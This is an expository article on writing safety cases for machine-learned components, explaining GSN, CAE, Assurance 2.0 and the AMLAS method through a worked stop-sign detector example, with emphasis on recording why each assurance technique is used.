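# Safety Arguments for Machine-Learned Systems: Recording Why Each Assurance Technique Is Used

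## Safety cases and the development of learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need one before they can enter service. Some authors prefer the broader term "assurance case", since the same kind of argument can support claims about security or other properties; assurance means justified confidence that a system has a given property. Engineers now also build safety-critical systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. One example is the software that finds road signs in a car's camera image. No settled list of tests and design methods guarantees that such a component is safe enough, so its developers have to argue that it is for each system, and they rebuild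 the component many times during development.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, either true or false, that the safety case sets out to support. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the London safety consultancy Adelard, gives examples as broad as "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation" and as narrow as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a recorded result, such as a test report, a review or a proof, that the developer offers to support a claim. The argument connects the evidence to the claims. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the computer scientist John Rushby describes it as a series of small steps, each of which supports one claim with evidence or with narrower claims. The narrower claims need steps of their own, until every line of reasoning ends in evidence.

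An argument like this falls short of proof because testers cannot run every path through a program of even moderate size, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. The judgement also depends on the setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that developers can claim safety for a component only in a particular system, with a particular role, environment and set of hazards.

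Most practitioners draw the argument as a diagram. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard language for these diagrams, currently defined in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). An invented example for a stop-sign detector uses four shapes. A rectangle at the top holds the main claim, "The detector recognises stop signs early enough for the car to stop." A hollow-headed arrow connects it to a box with rounded sides beside it, which gives the context, "UK public roads, by day, at up to 30 mph." A solid-headed arrow runs down from the main claim to a second rectangle with a narrower claim, "On new images from these roads, the detector misses at most one stop sign in a thousand." Another solid-headed arrow runs from this rectangle to a circle that refers to the evidence, "Verification test report."

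Nothing in those four boxes explains why one miss in a thousand is few enough, or why the test images resemble the roads the car will use. In GSN, an author can give such reasons by putting a parallelogram, called a strategy, between a claim and its sub-claims to describe the reasoning, and by attaching an oval marked "J" with a justification. The working group treats both as optional. Rushby objects that when an author leaves them out, each reader supplies their own reason, and two readers may supply different ones without noticing.

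The Claims, Arguments, Evidence form (CAE), developed by Adelard, has the same basic parts as GSN, but its arrows run from the support up to the claim. The larger difference is that CAE authors tend to write out the justification for each step at some length, while GSN authors rely more on the shape of the diagram. Adelard still allows authors to omit the argument box where the intended audience will find the approach straightforward.

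### From reactors to software

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the late 1950s, when British operators wrote them for reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. These early cases were essentially narratives about the design and the reasons for it. According to Rushby, the narrative form became inadequate in the late 1970s, when Britain considered buying an American type of reactor that relied on computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into a narrative safety case, so they began to require an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the safety goals.

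Safety arguments written as ordinary prose were hard to follow. Researchers at the University of York reported in 1995 that they had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied before they could find its argument. York had begun work on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) a few years earlier, in a project with Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and other firms, and Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) in the same decade. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, trace both notations to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. They also stress an idea both groups shared, that engineers should develop the safety case together with the system and maintain it for as long as the system runs.

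Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have also taken up safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the research on them for concentrating on the decision to release a model. In the older safety-case tradition, safety also depends on the decisions developers make before and after release. A learned component requires many such decisions, many of them about data.

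### How a team makes a learned component

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for producing evidence about learned components and groups them by lifecycle stage: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Later work on safety cases for machine learning has largely kept these stages, usually adding one for requirements at the start.

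The team first sets requirements for the learned component, based on what the whole system needs to be safe. High average accuracy is a poor substitute for these requirements because errors have different consequences. If the sign detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it misjudges the position of a sign meant for vehicles leaving a motorway, so that the sign seems to apply to the main carriageway, the car may brake abruptly in fast traffic.

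The team collects, cleans and labels data, and often creates more by altering existing examples, which engineers call augmentation. According to the survey, the data should be relevant (German road signs would not suit a car used in Britain), complete across the conditions of use, balanced between common and rare cases, and accurate in their measurements and labels. The developers use part of the data to train models and another part, the internal test data, to compare candidate models. A separate team keeps the verification data. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, advise that team to withhold the verification data until the developers have a final model, and to look for difficult and rare cases.

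In supervised learning, the most common form of training, the training set consists of *n* pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an input such as an image and each *y* is its correct label. The method assumes that *y* = *f*(*x*) for some unknown function *f*. Training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f* by adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce a "loss", which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the labels. The aim is for *h* to work on inputs outside the training set too.

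In conventional software, programmers normally refine requirements into specifications and specifications into code, and reviewers can compare each level with the one above. For a learned component, the data replace the detailed specification. Nobody writes *f* down, and a reviewer cannot check a line of *h* against a line of the requirements. The possible inputs are also too numerous to list, since one high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers.

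During testing, the developers try each candidate model on the internal test data. When one looks good enough, the separate team runs it on the verification data and may also try to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. The word "validation" can confuse newcomers because in machine learning it means the developers' own frequent checks during training, whereas software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

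During deployment, engineers integrate the model with the rest of the system, monitor it in operation and update it, either by retraining it offline or, in some designs, by letting it keep learning in use.

### Why the order is irregular

Few projects go through these stages once, in order. In the journal version of the survey, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) describe the process as a spiral with several routes back. If training produces no satisfactory model, the team returns to the data. If a model fails verification, the team returns to the data or to training, depending on what went wrong. Experience in operation also supplies new data and new reasons to retrain. Paterson and colleagues, whose AMLAS method builds a safety case alongside these stages, describe a verification test that exposes conditions in which the model breaks its safety requirements. The team may then have to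 rewrite the robustness requirement before it collects any new data.

Much of the work also produces nothing usable. Developers vary the model's structure and hyperparameters (the settings that control training) by hand, trying to satisfy acceptance criteria that may conflict, and they drop the attempts that fail. Picardi and colleagues regard such ad hoc experimentation as unacceptable for safety-related systems. They propose a development log in which the team records each change to the training process, the problem that prompted it and the reason for the choice. An abandoned attempt then still has some value, because later team members can learn why it failed.

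In transfer learning, a team takes a model that others have trained for a related task and trains it further on its own data. This can save a great deal of labour, but the team inherits choices it did not make, including what the original data contained and lacked. Ashmore and colleagues warn that malicious entries in a reused data set can plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave as an attacker wishes on particular inputs, and they list detecting such backdoors as an unsolved problem. A model that somebody else trained on such data could bring the backdoor into the team's system.

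Training usually starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order, so two runs with the same data and settings generally produce different models unless the team controls every source of randomness. The two models may have almost equal average scores but fail on different images. A test report is therefore direct evidence only about the model that the team tested.

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes a draft rule from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority requiring all evidence about air-traffic software to come from a known executable version of the program. For a learned component, a known version has to include the data, the settings and the training run as well as the code.

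### Fixed-process and goal-based standards

The same draft rule was part of a wider change in how regulators write requirements. A fixed-process standard sets the activities, objectives or techniques in advance, usually by level of criticality, while a goal-based standard sets what the developer must show and leaves the developer to argue how. Penny and colleagues give the example of a cliff, where a fixed-process rule would require a rail one metre high along the edge and a goal-based rule would require that nobody fall over it. They argue that fixed-process rules distil past experience, go out of date as technology changes, and encourage firms to treat safety as the regulator's responsibility. They were not neutral, since some worked for the authority drafting the rule and the others for Adelard, but their point about ageing is hard to dispute. Becht (2010), in *Moving Towards Goal-based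 Safety Management*, counts the widely used functional-safety standard IEC 61508 among those that require specific techniques, and concedes that this works well for some systems. Pure examples of either kind are rare, and the UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found mostly hybrids, such as goals with non-binding guidelines.

A list of techniques can be a good basis for trust when long experience and broad agreement support it. Aviation is the best example. The industry has collected its best practice in successive editions of one guideline since the 1980s, and Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty software requirements. He also observed that the current edition, DO-178C, gives no explicit rationale for its methods. Developers could largely do without one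 because of the industry's record.

Learned components have no comparable record. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that machine learning had "no established practice for safety" and considerable variation in how people design it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, sets out phases and steps but prescribes no specific method for many of them, including risk assessment and system evaluation. The 2021 version of the lifecycle survey matches eighteen methods to the data stage alone and lists eleven open challenges. One is how to measure whether the data cover the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Ashmore and colleagues decline to rank the challenges because their importance depends on the setting. A developer who reads the survey still has to choose among the methods.

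Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found very little research on whether written safety arguments improve safety. They also acknowledge a rival view that the effort would be better spent on detailed standards for each domain. That alternative is difficult for learned components, however, because whoever writes the standard must first know which techniques work.

Developers have to record why they use each technique so that somebody can check the reason. Suppose that stop signs half hidden by branches are rare in the training data, and the team gives those images more weight during training. This is a common remedy for unbalanced data, but Ashmore and colleagues note that it can be ineffective in deep neural networks that go through the data many times. The entry "class weighting applied" would be true whether or not the weighting helped. If the team instead writes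 that weighting raised the detection of half-hidden signs in this network, and names the two training runs it compared, a reviewer can check the reason against the results and ask for the comparison again when the team retrains the model.

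## How an argument records the reason for each technique

A developer may note in a training log that class weighting helped the detector find half-hidden signs, but assessors may never open that log. For an assessor to find this reason for using class weighting, the developer has to attach it to the claim that depends on it. Engineers can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much support the reason itself must have.

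### Notes on the diagram

In GSN, a reason usually goes in a justification, an oval marked "J", which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines as a statement of rationale. It gives the author's reason for including a claim, wording it a certain way or choosing a certain line of argument, without changing the claim's meaning. For example, the claim that the stop-sign detector misses at most one sign in a thousand might have the justification, "The hazard analysis allows this many misses, given the other protections in the car."

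Assumptions and context boxes look similar to justifications. An assumption, drawn as an oval marked "A", is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as "The camera lens is clean." A context box sets the scope, such as "UK public roads, by day." Both apply to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches them, whereas a justification applies only to its own claim or strategy. If lenses turn out to get dirty, the team has to reread everything under that assumption, while a bad justification directly affects only one step.

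GSN's rules allow a justification on a claim or a strategy, but not on the circle that refers to evidence, so the developer has to explain the choice of a test on the claim above it. A more serious weakness is that nobody has to support a justification. SCSC's *GSN and SACM*, which maps GSN onto a common data model for assurance cases, labels an assumption "assumed" and a justification "axiomatic". In the working group's example of a justification, the author defends a method by saying that "Domain Standard 123" permits it, but doesn't explain why the method suits this system.

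### Arguments about confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, put such reasons in a separate "confidence argument". They attach it to the safety argument at an assurance claim point, marked with a small black square. GSN now includes the symbol. The square can sit on the arrow between a claim and its sub-claims, where the argument's author asserts that the sub-claims are enough. It can also sit on the link to a context box or an item of evidence, where the author asserts that the context is right or the evidence sufficient.

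In the confidence argument, the author gives grounds for believing the assertion, shows that the team has looked for gaps in its knowledge, and explains why the remaining gaps are acceptable. For evidence, the author argues separately that it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and that it is appropriate to the claim. Hawkins and colleagues find that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. They list several ways software tests can mislead. The test cases may fail to capture the safety requirement or may cover too little, the testers may depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, and the oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct) may be faulty. For an image classifier, the labels act as the oracle, so if a stop sign is wrongly labelled, the test can count the classifier's failure to recognise it as correct.

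Their main example is a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument refers to a design document. The word processor might have corrupted the document. The authors answer that no such faults have been reported in the field, and that tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document anyway. A patient might also have altered the pump, so even an accurate document would no longer describe it. They answer that no tampering has been reported, and that checks inside the pump would probably detect it.

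Hawkins and colleagues concede that a large safety argument may have too many assertions for each to get a confidence argument, and advise starting with those that matter most to risk reduction. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) argues that a special confidence argument is unnecessary, because confidence in a claim already depends on confidence in its justification as well as in its premises. The two approaches differ largely in layout. Both require somebody to defend the reason, whereas the oval marked "J" only requires somebody to state it.

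Much of the case for trustworthiness concerns people and tools. The GSN working group tells reviewers to ask whether competent people produced and checked the evidence, and to lose confidence as they find mistakes in it. It also warns that two pieces of evidence may look independent when both started from the same flawed model. For tools, it uses the aviation guideline DO-178C's distinction between those whose output becomes part of the product and those with an ancillary role. By that distinction, the software that trains a classifier is in the first group, and a program that alters test images is in the second. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends packaging each result with details of how it was produced, including the oracle, how the team generated the tests, the computer it used, and the versions of the software and requirements. A cryptographic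 checksum on the package then reveals any later alteration.

Core GSN has no symbol for a technique that the team considered and dropped. Such a technique belongs in the development log that Picardi and colleagues propose, where a reviewer can check whether the team compared the chosen technique with any alternatives.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out a stricter form of CAE that calls for a defended reason at every step. In a conventional argument, the writer may connect claims in any way, and readers then have to work out what each connection means. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes the meaning of GSN diagrams as still largely informal, so experts have to judge how to read a decomposition logically.

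Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, called blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the blocks by analyzing real cases. A block generally includes a side-claim, an extra claim that must be true for the step to work. The examples in this table are invented.

| Block | What the author does | Example for the stop-sign detector | Side-claim |
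|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Early enough to stop" becomes "at 40 metres or more" | At 30 mph the car can stop within 40 metres |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Results on a laboratory computer support a claim about the computer in the car | Both computers give the same output for the same image |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | "By day" becomes sun, cloud and rain | The list covers all daytime conditions and their combinations |
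| Calculation | Computes or proves a value | Missing one image in ten gives one chance in a thousand of missing three in a row | Misses in successive images are independent |
| Evidence incorporation | Uses evidence to support a claim about what it records | A test report supports "the model missed 4 of 5,000 signs" | The report is about this version of the model |

The calculation row shows why the side-claim is worth writing down. The arithmetic is correct (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), but the side-claim is probably false, because successive images of one sign look much alike and a detector that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next.

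In logical form, if *P* is the parent claim, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the sub-claims and *W* is the side-claim, then each step has the form

(*W* ∧ *C*₁ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ) ⇒ *P*

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". Logically *W* is just one more sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it apart because it has a different job, which is to establish that the others are enough. The author also writes a narrative justification for each step. Unlike a GSN justification, a side-claim can have evidence or a whole argument beneath it, and an author who leaves it unsupported has to mark it openly as an assumption. Authors are tempted to skip it all the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits side-claims for conciseness, while saying that a real application would need them in detail.

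The same reasons recur from one project to the next, so Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write them up once, outside the safety case. They call this write-up a theory. For a testing method, it would explain how to carry out the tests, why they are useful and which claims they can support. A developer would then cite the theory and argue only that it applies to their system. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude that standards bodies "should deliver theories not guidelines". Learned components lack established practice, so a team building one will often have to write the theory as well as apply it.

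### What a test measures and what it shows

Bloomfield and Rushby usually go from evidence to a safety claim in two steps. The first, evidence incorporation, supports a claim about "something measured", such as the number of signs a model missed. The second, usually a substitution, goes from that claim to one about "something useful", such as how the model will perform on the road. The reason for choosing a technique belongs mostly in the second step.

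Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. The data came only from planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The counts therefore showed how much damage each part could take without bringing the plane down, and planes with badly damaged engines were missing from the sample. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, although the counts had seemed to favour the fuselage.

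The measured claim must also be worded carefully. In the 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an analyst extracting the claim "Passed N tests" from a test report. Because almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if nobody counts the failures, they change the claim to *N* successive demands without a failure, and no other failures, before using it to support a claim about reliability.

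Developers have also tried the method on general-purpose AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a substitution step with a side-claim in an example about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It describes the resulting fragment as incomplete.

### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever the sub-claims and side-claim are true. It is inductive if they make the parent claim likely but not certain. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished argument to be deductive unless an inductive one is strictly necessary. They argue that if the sub-claims merely suggest the parent claim, either the reasoning is wrong or something is missing, and the missing part could hide a safety flaw. To write a side-claim, the author has to state the doubt that an inductive step leaves unstated, so a reviewer can ask for evidence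 about it.

Most of the field is less strict and accepts inductive arguments. Hawkins and colleagues say that inductive steps typically dominate safety arguments, and the GSN working group calls such arguments "generally inductive" and warns reviewers against chasing an unattainable deductive one. In the group's example, an observer sees a vehicle travelling at 80 mph and concludes that the driver is breaking the speed limit, which would be wrong if the vehicle were on a private road. A critic can, in principle, always think of another such exception.

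Bloomfield and Rushby could repair that step with the side-claim "The road is public and has a limit below 80 mph", which somebody can check. Other side-claims are much harder to check. "We have identified every hazard" makes a decomposition over hazards deductive, but the only possible evidence for it is that competent people searched diligently with a good method. This moves the uncertainty to the side-claim without reducing it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and describe the premises of their arguments as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. They also allow inductive steps early in development, provided the author adds an unsupported side-claim, "something missing here", as a reminder.

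The 2024 paper on confidence mainly addresses conventional systems, whose developers choose an architecture to match the requirements and can explain why. Bloomfield and Rushby add in the 2022 report that it may be infeasible to find such reasons afterwards for a system that uses machine learning, because the system lacks the structure that would supply them. For an image classifier, the side-claim will often be that the test images resemble the real ones in every way that affects the model's output, which nobody can deduce from the design. Requiring deductive steps is still useful because it makes the developer write this claim down, but the step is only as strong as the evidence for the claim.

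### A record for one robustness test

A robustness test checks whether a model still works when its inputs change in ways that will occur in use. Suppose the stop-sign detector contains a classifier that decides whether a small image cut from the camera picture shows a stop sign, and the team is worried about motion blur. This invented record combines the devices described above for a single test.

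| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim served | On motion-blurred images from UK public roads, by day, at up to 30 mph, the classifier misses at most one stop sign in 1,000. |
| Test and result | The verification team took clear images of 6,000 different stop signs and used a program to add 12 pixels of blur. The classifier missed 1. The team had set a limit of 1 miss before the test. |
| Why this technique | The hazard analysis lists blur as a cause of missed signs. The verification data include only 140 stop signs with real blur, too few to check a rate of one in 1,000. |
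| What it cannot show | How the classifier copes with rain, glare, dirt or defaced signs, or with kinds of blur that the program does not imitate. |
| Alternatives rejected | *Collecting real blurred images.* The team would need at least 3,000, which at the present rate means photographing about 125,000 more stop signs. It rejected this on cost. *Formal verification.* The team's tool can prove results only for much smaller changes to an image than blur makes. |
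| Assumptions | Added blur is at least as hard for the classifier as real blur (weak support: no misses on the 140 real examples). The camera produces at most 12 pixels of blur at 30 mph. The 6,000 signs are typical of these roads. The developers did not train the classifier with the same blur program. |
| Versions | Classifier 4.2, training data 11, verification data 3, blur program 1.4. |
| What would void it | Retraining the classifier, changing the camera or its exposure time, allowing speeds above 30 mph, or giving the developers access to the verification data. |

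A reviewer can use the figures to check how much the test supports. If the classifier missed one artificially blurred sign in 1,000, the team would expect about 6 misses in 6,000. The chance of seeing at most 1 would be about *e*⁻⁶ × (1 + 6), or 1.7%. The test is therefore good evidence for the measured claim that the miss rate on artificially blurred images is below the limit.

The useful claim is about real blur, but the evidence for it is weak. A classifier that missed 1% of signs with real blur, ten times the permitted rate, would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding all 140 real examples (0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24). A reviewer who sees this might ask the team to add a few hundred more real examples or limit the claim.

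The entry could instead read "Robustness test done because the standard requires it." That may be true, and the team may have run the same test, but the reviewer cannot tell from it which claim loses support if the manufacturer fits a new camera, and would have no reason to ask about the 140 images. The entry does help someone checking compliance, and a developer can keep that information as well. In a drone example, Bloomfield and Rushby add a secondary argument with a table of the standard's objectives, each linked to the place where the main argument meets it. Any objective that the main argument leaves unmet becomes a recorded doubt, called a defeater, for the team to resolve.

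### Reasons written after the choice

In the record above, the team admits that it ruled out collecting more images because of the cost. A less candid team could have chosen artificial blur because it was cheap, then made up a technical reason a year later when an assessor asked. The assessor could not have detected this from the wording. Even honest engineers tend to find reasons for what they have already done, because their task is to build a case for their own system.

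A team can legitimately choose a technique because it takes less effort. Hawkins and colleagues expect the effort a team puts into closing a gap in its knowledge to reflect the risk the gap poses. But the assessor can judge whether the saving was worth the risk only if the record mentions the saving.

The frameworks address this partly by specifying when the argument is written. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) have the team finish each development stage by writing the relevant part of the argument, including its trade-offs and assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that developers often write the safety case afterwards, for example when they reuse a system for a new purpose or buy a component, but insist that writing a case cannot create reasons that the design lacked. In *Developing Compelling Safety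 Cases*, Hawkins (2025) criticises current practice for after-the-fact assurance, confirmation bias and treating safety cases as paperwork. He expects improving the process to help more than new notations or tools.

Recording the reason for a technique early makes it harder to invent a false one later, particularly if the team sets the pass limit before it sees the result. This only partly solves the problem for learned components, because when a failed test sends the team back to an earlier stage, the team can adjust the reason to fit the result. The team therefore has to keep the old entries in the log, with their dates, beside the new ones.

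Someone also has to understand the reason for each technique and take responsibility for it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) worries that safety cases are drifting towards document production, and that automated tools will produce coherent arguments that nobody involved understands. He proposes a Personal Understanding Statement, in which each participant sets out what they understand about the system in a form that others can challenge. He pairs it with an Understanding Basis, which justifies why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision at hand. He cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. An engineer who had only inherited the blur test would probably struggle to explain why the limit was 12 pixels. Bloomfield describes the method as work in progress,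 so its value in practice is still unknown.

The GSN working group recommends reviewing the argument several times during the project, starting early enough to question the choice of strategy. It suggests involving the people who will decide on acceptance or, if that isn't possible, colleagues with some independence from the work. Reviewers should first make sure they understand the argument, then check its structure and whether it is explicit enough, and only then challenge the reasoning. They should also examine the evidence to confirm that it supports the claims. This takes skill and time. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), participants said that barriers to assessing confidence included inadequate guidance and the difficulty of redoing the assessment when the argument changes.

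Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that these reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team might build a "countercase", an argument that the main claim is false. That team has the easier task because one strong objection is enough. For the blur test, it could photograph a few hundred signs from a car on a rough road and count how many the classifier misses.

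## Tracing evidence from hazard to test result: the AMLAS method

A record like the one for the blur test gives the reason for using a single technique. A reviewer also needs to know where the test's limit of one miss in 1,000 came from, and whether the hazards of the whole car justify it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, links hazards to test results in six stages, from the safety requirements for the whole system to tests on the hardware in the finished product. Hawkins and colleagues published the guidance in 2021. Paterson and colleagues revised it in their 2025 journal article, which follows a stop-sign detector through all six stages.

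In each stage the team produces documents, called artefacts, and uses them to fill in an argument pattern, a ready-made GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets. In the first pattern, for example, "{ML component}" becomes "The object detection component". The patterns connect, so a reader can trace a test report up to the hazard behind it and back down again. The table gives the main contents of each stage. In it, "model requirements" means ML safety requirements, the AMLAS term for safety requirements in a form that engineers can measure on a model.

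| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Main claim | Where the team must give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment | Why the descriptions are adequate (recommended where needed) |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Model requirements; results of validating them | The model meets the model requirements, and these are a valid translation | How the team translated the requirements; why its validation is enough |
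| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; a log | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Why the data requirements are enough; choices made in collecting data; any shortfall |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient | Model type, settings and process; why the internal results are good enough |
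| 5. Verification | Model requirements; verification data; the model | Test and proof results; a log | The model meets each model requirement on new inputs | Choice of methods; why the test data are enough; why any property proved matches the requirement |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, environment and hardware | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system | Why the integration tests are enough; any difference from the assumed hardware or software |

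### Stage 1: from the hazard to three requirements

The safety engineers start from the hazard of a missed stop sign. They decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance to get the permitted chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they work out how many frames it must be detected in for the car to respond. They then set the distance at which detection must begin, using the car's highest speed and its worst braking on a bad road.

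Paterson and colleagues describe these steps without printing the arithmetic. They arrive at three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability of detecting a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detected position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

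SR2 is included because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. SR3 covers signs that apply to a different road or lane.

These requirements depend on the rest of the car, as a rough calculation shows. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 180 frames. Under SR1, the detector could miss the sign in nine of them. But if the testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector could find nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame, never find the twentieth, and still score 95%. SR2 would allow up to 18 false detections a minute at the same frame rate, so another component has to wait for several detections before the car brakes.

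SR1 to SR3 do not mention machine learning and would also apply to a hand-programmed detector. Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to consider backup components and human oversight, which may reduce what the learned component has to achieve. The argument for this stage explicitly assumes that the system's safety engineers have identified the right requirements, an assumption the engineers must support in the safety case for the whole car.

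### Stage 2: translating the requirements for the model

A model outputs numbers, so the team must restate each safety requirement in terms of those numbers. In an example from the 2021 guidance, a pedestrian detector must identify people near a crossing "in their correct position". The model's version of this requirement is that each box it draws may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole person. The team must set at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness.

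Paterson and colleagues write two model requirements for the stop-sign detector. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR2 requires the same score across a list of weather, light and damage conditions.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, explain how engineers calculate average precision. The detector draws a box around each sign it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The tester compares the box with one drawn by a person, using the intersection over union (IoU):

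IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that they cover together

If the IoU is above a set limit, often 0.5, the detection is a true positive (TP). A detection with no matching sign is a false positive (FP), and a sign with no matching detection is a false negative (FN). The tester then calculates

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of signs that the detector finds. Both depend on the minimum confidence score a detection needs to count. The tester varies this threshold, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve as the average precision. The mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all object types. MLR1 concerns only stop signs, so here the mean average precision equals the average precision for stop signs.

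Paterson and colleagues say the measure combines "a weighted assessment of the three safety requirements". But a high score doesn't establish that a detector meets any of the three, as these invented examples show. Each detector's test set contains 100 stop signs.

| Detector | Behaviour | Average precision | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds 90 signs, with no false detections | 0.90 | Misses 10% of signs, and SR1 allows 5% |
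| B | Finds all 100 signs, with 11 false detections spread evenly over the confidence scores | 0.90 | May break SR2 |
| C | Finds all 100 signs, with no false detections, but every box only just passes the overlap limit | 1.00 | May break SR3 |

Whether detector B breaks SR2 depends on how many test pictures had no stop sign, which average precision does not take into account. If its 11 false detections came from 200 such pictures, the rate is 5.5% per frame, far above the limit, but if they came from 2,000, the rate is 0.55% and the detector passes. The average precision is 0.90 in both cases.

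For detector C, suppose a sign is 60 metres away and the box is 1.4 times too wide and 1.4 times too tall. The IoU is 1 ÷ 1.4², or 0.51, so the detection counts as correct. If the car judges distance only from the sign's apparent size, it will place the sign about 43 metres away, an error of 17 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the box could be at most 2% too wide and 2% too tall, which means an IoU of at least about 0.96. A car with other sensors could tolerate a looser box, but the team would have to show that.

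Oksuz and colleagues make the same point with three sets of detections for one image that have equal average precision but very different faults. They add that the score barely reflects how well the boxes fit once they pass the limit. MLR1 does not specify the limit, and Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, note that one well-known benchmark uses 0.5 and another 0.7. They also object that such measures ignore an object's distance and speed, so a sign missed at 10 metres counts the same as one missed at 70. Another problem is that average precision covers all confidence thresholds, while the car will run at only one.

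Paterson and colleagues recognise that the choice of 0.90 needs justifying, and ask the developer to show that the detector satisfies all three safety requirements at that value. But their check for SR3 proves the converse of what is needed. They want the developer to measure distances in the development images and show that boxes with too little overlap also break the 1.2-metre limit, which would prove only that the overlap test is not too strict. The developer needs to prove that every box that passes the test is within the limit.

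The choice of measure also fits badly with the 2021 guidance, in which Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements tied to safety-related outputs, "not just generic performance measures", and warn against relying on a single measure. A team could instead fix the confidence threshold and set separate limits for missed signs, false detections per frame and position error. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a more direct way to set such limits for another sign detector. It starts with the failure rate the system can tolerate and the rule for confirming a sign, and from these derives the permitted chance of a miss in each image.

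For example, suppose the car confirms a sign when at least six frames out of ten contain a detection, and the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of failing to confirm the sign would be about 6 in 100,000. Misses in successive frames tend to cluster, so the team would have to measure how much they cluster, but a reviewer could still see how the 5% miss rate affects the car's chance of confirming a sign.

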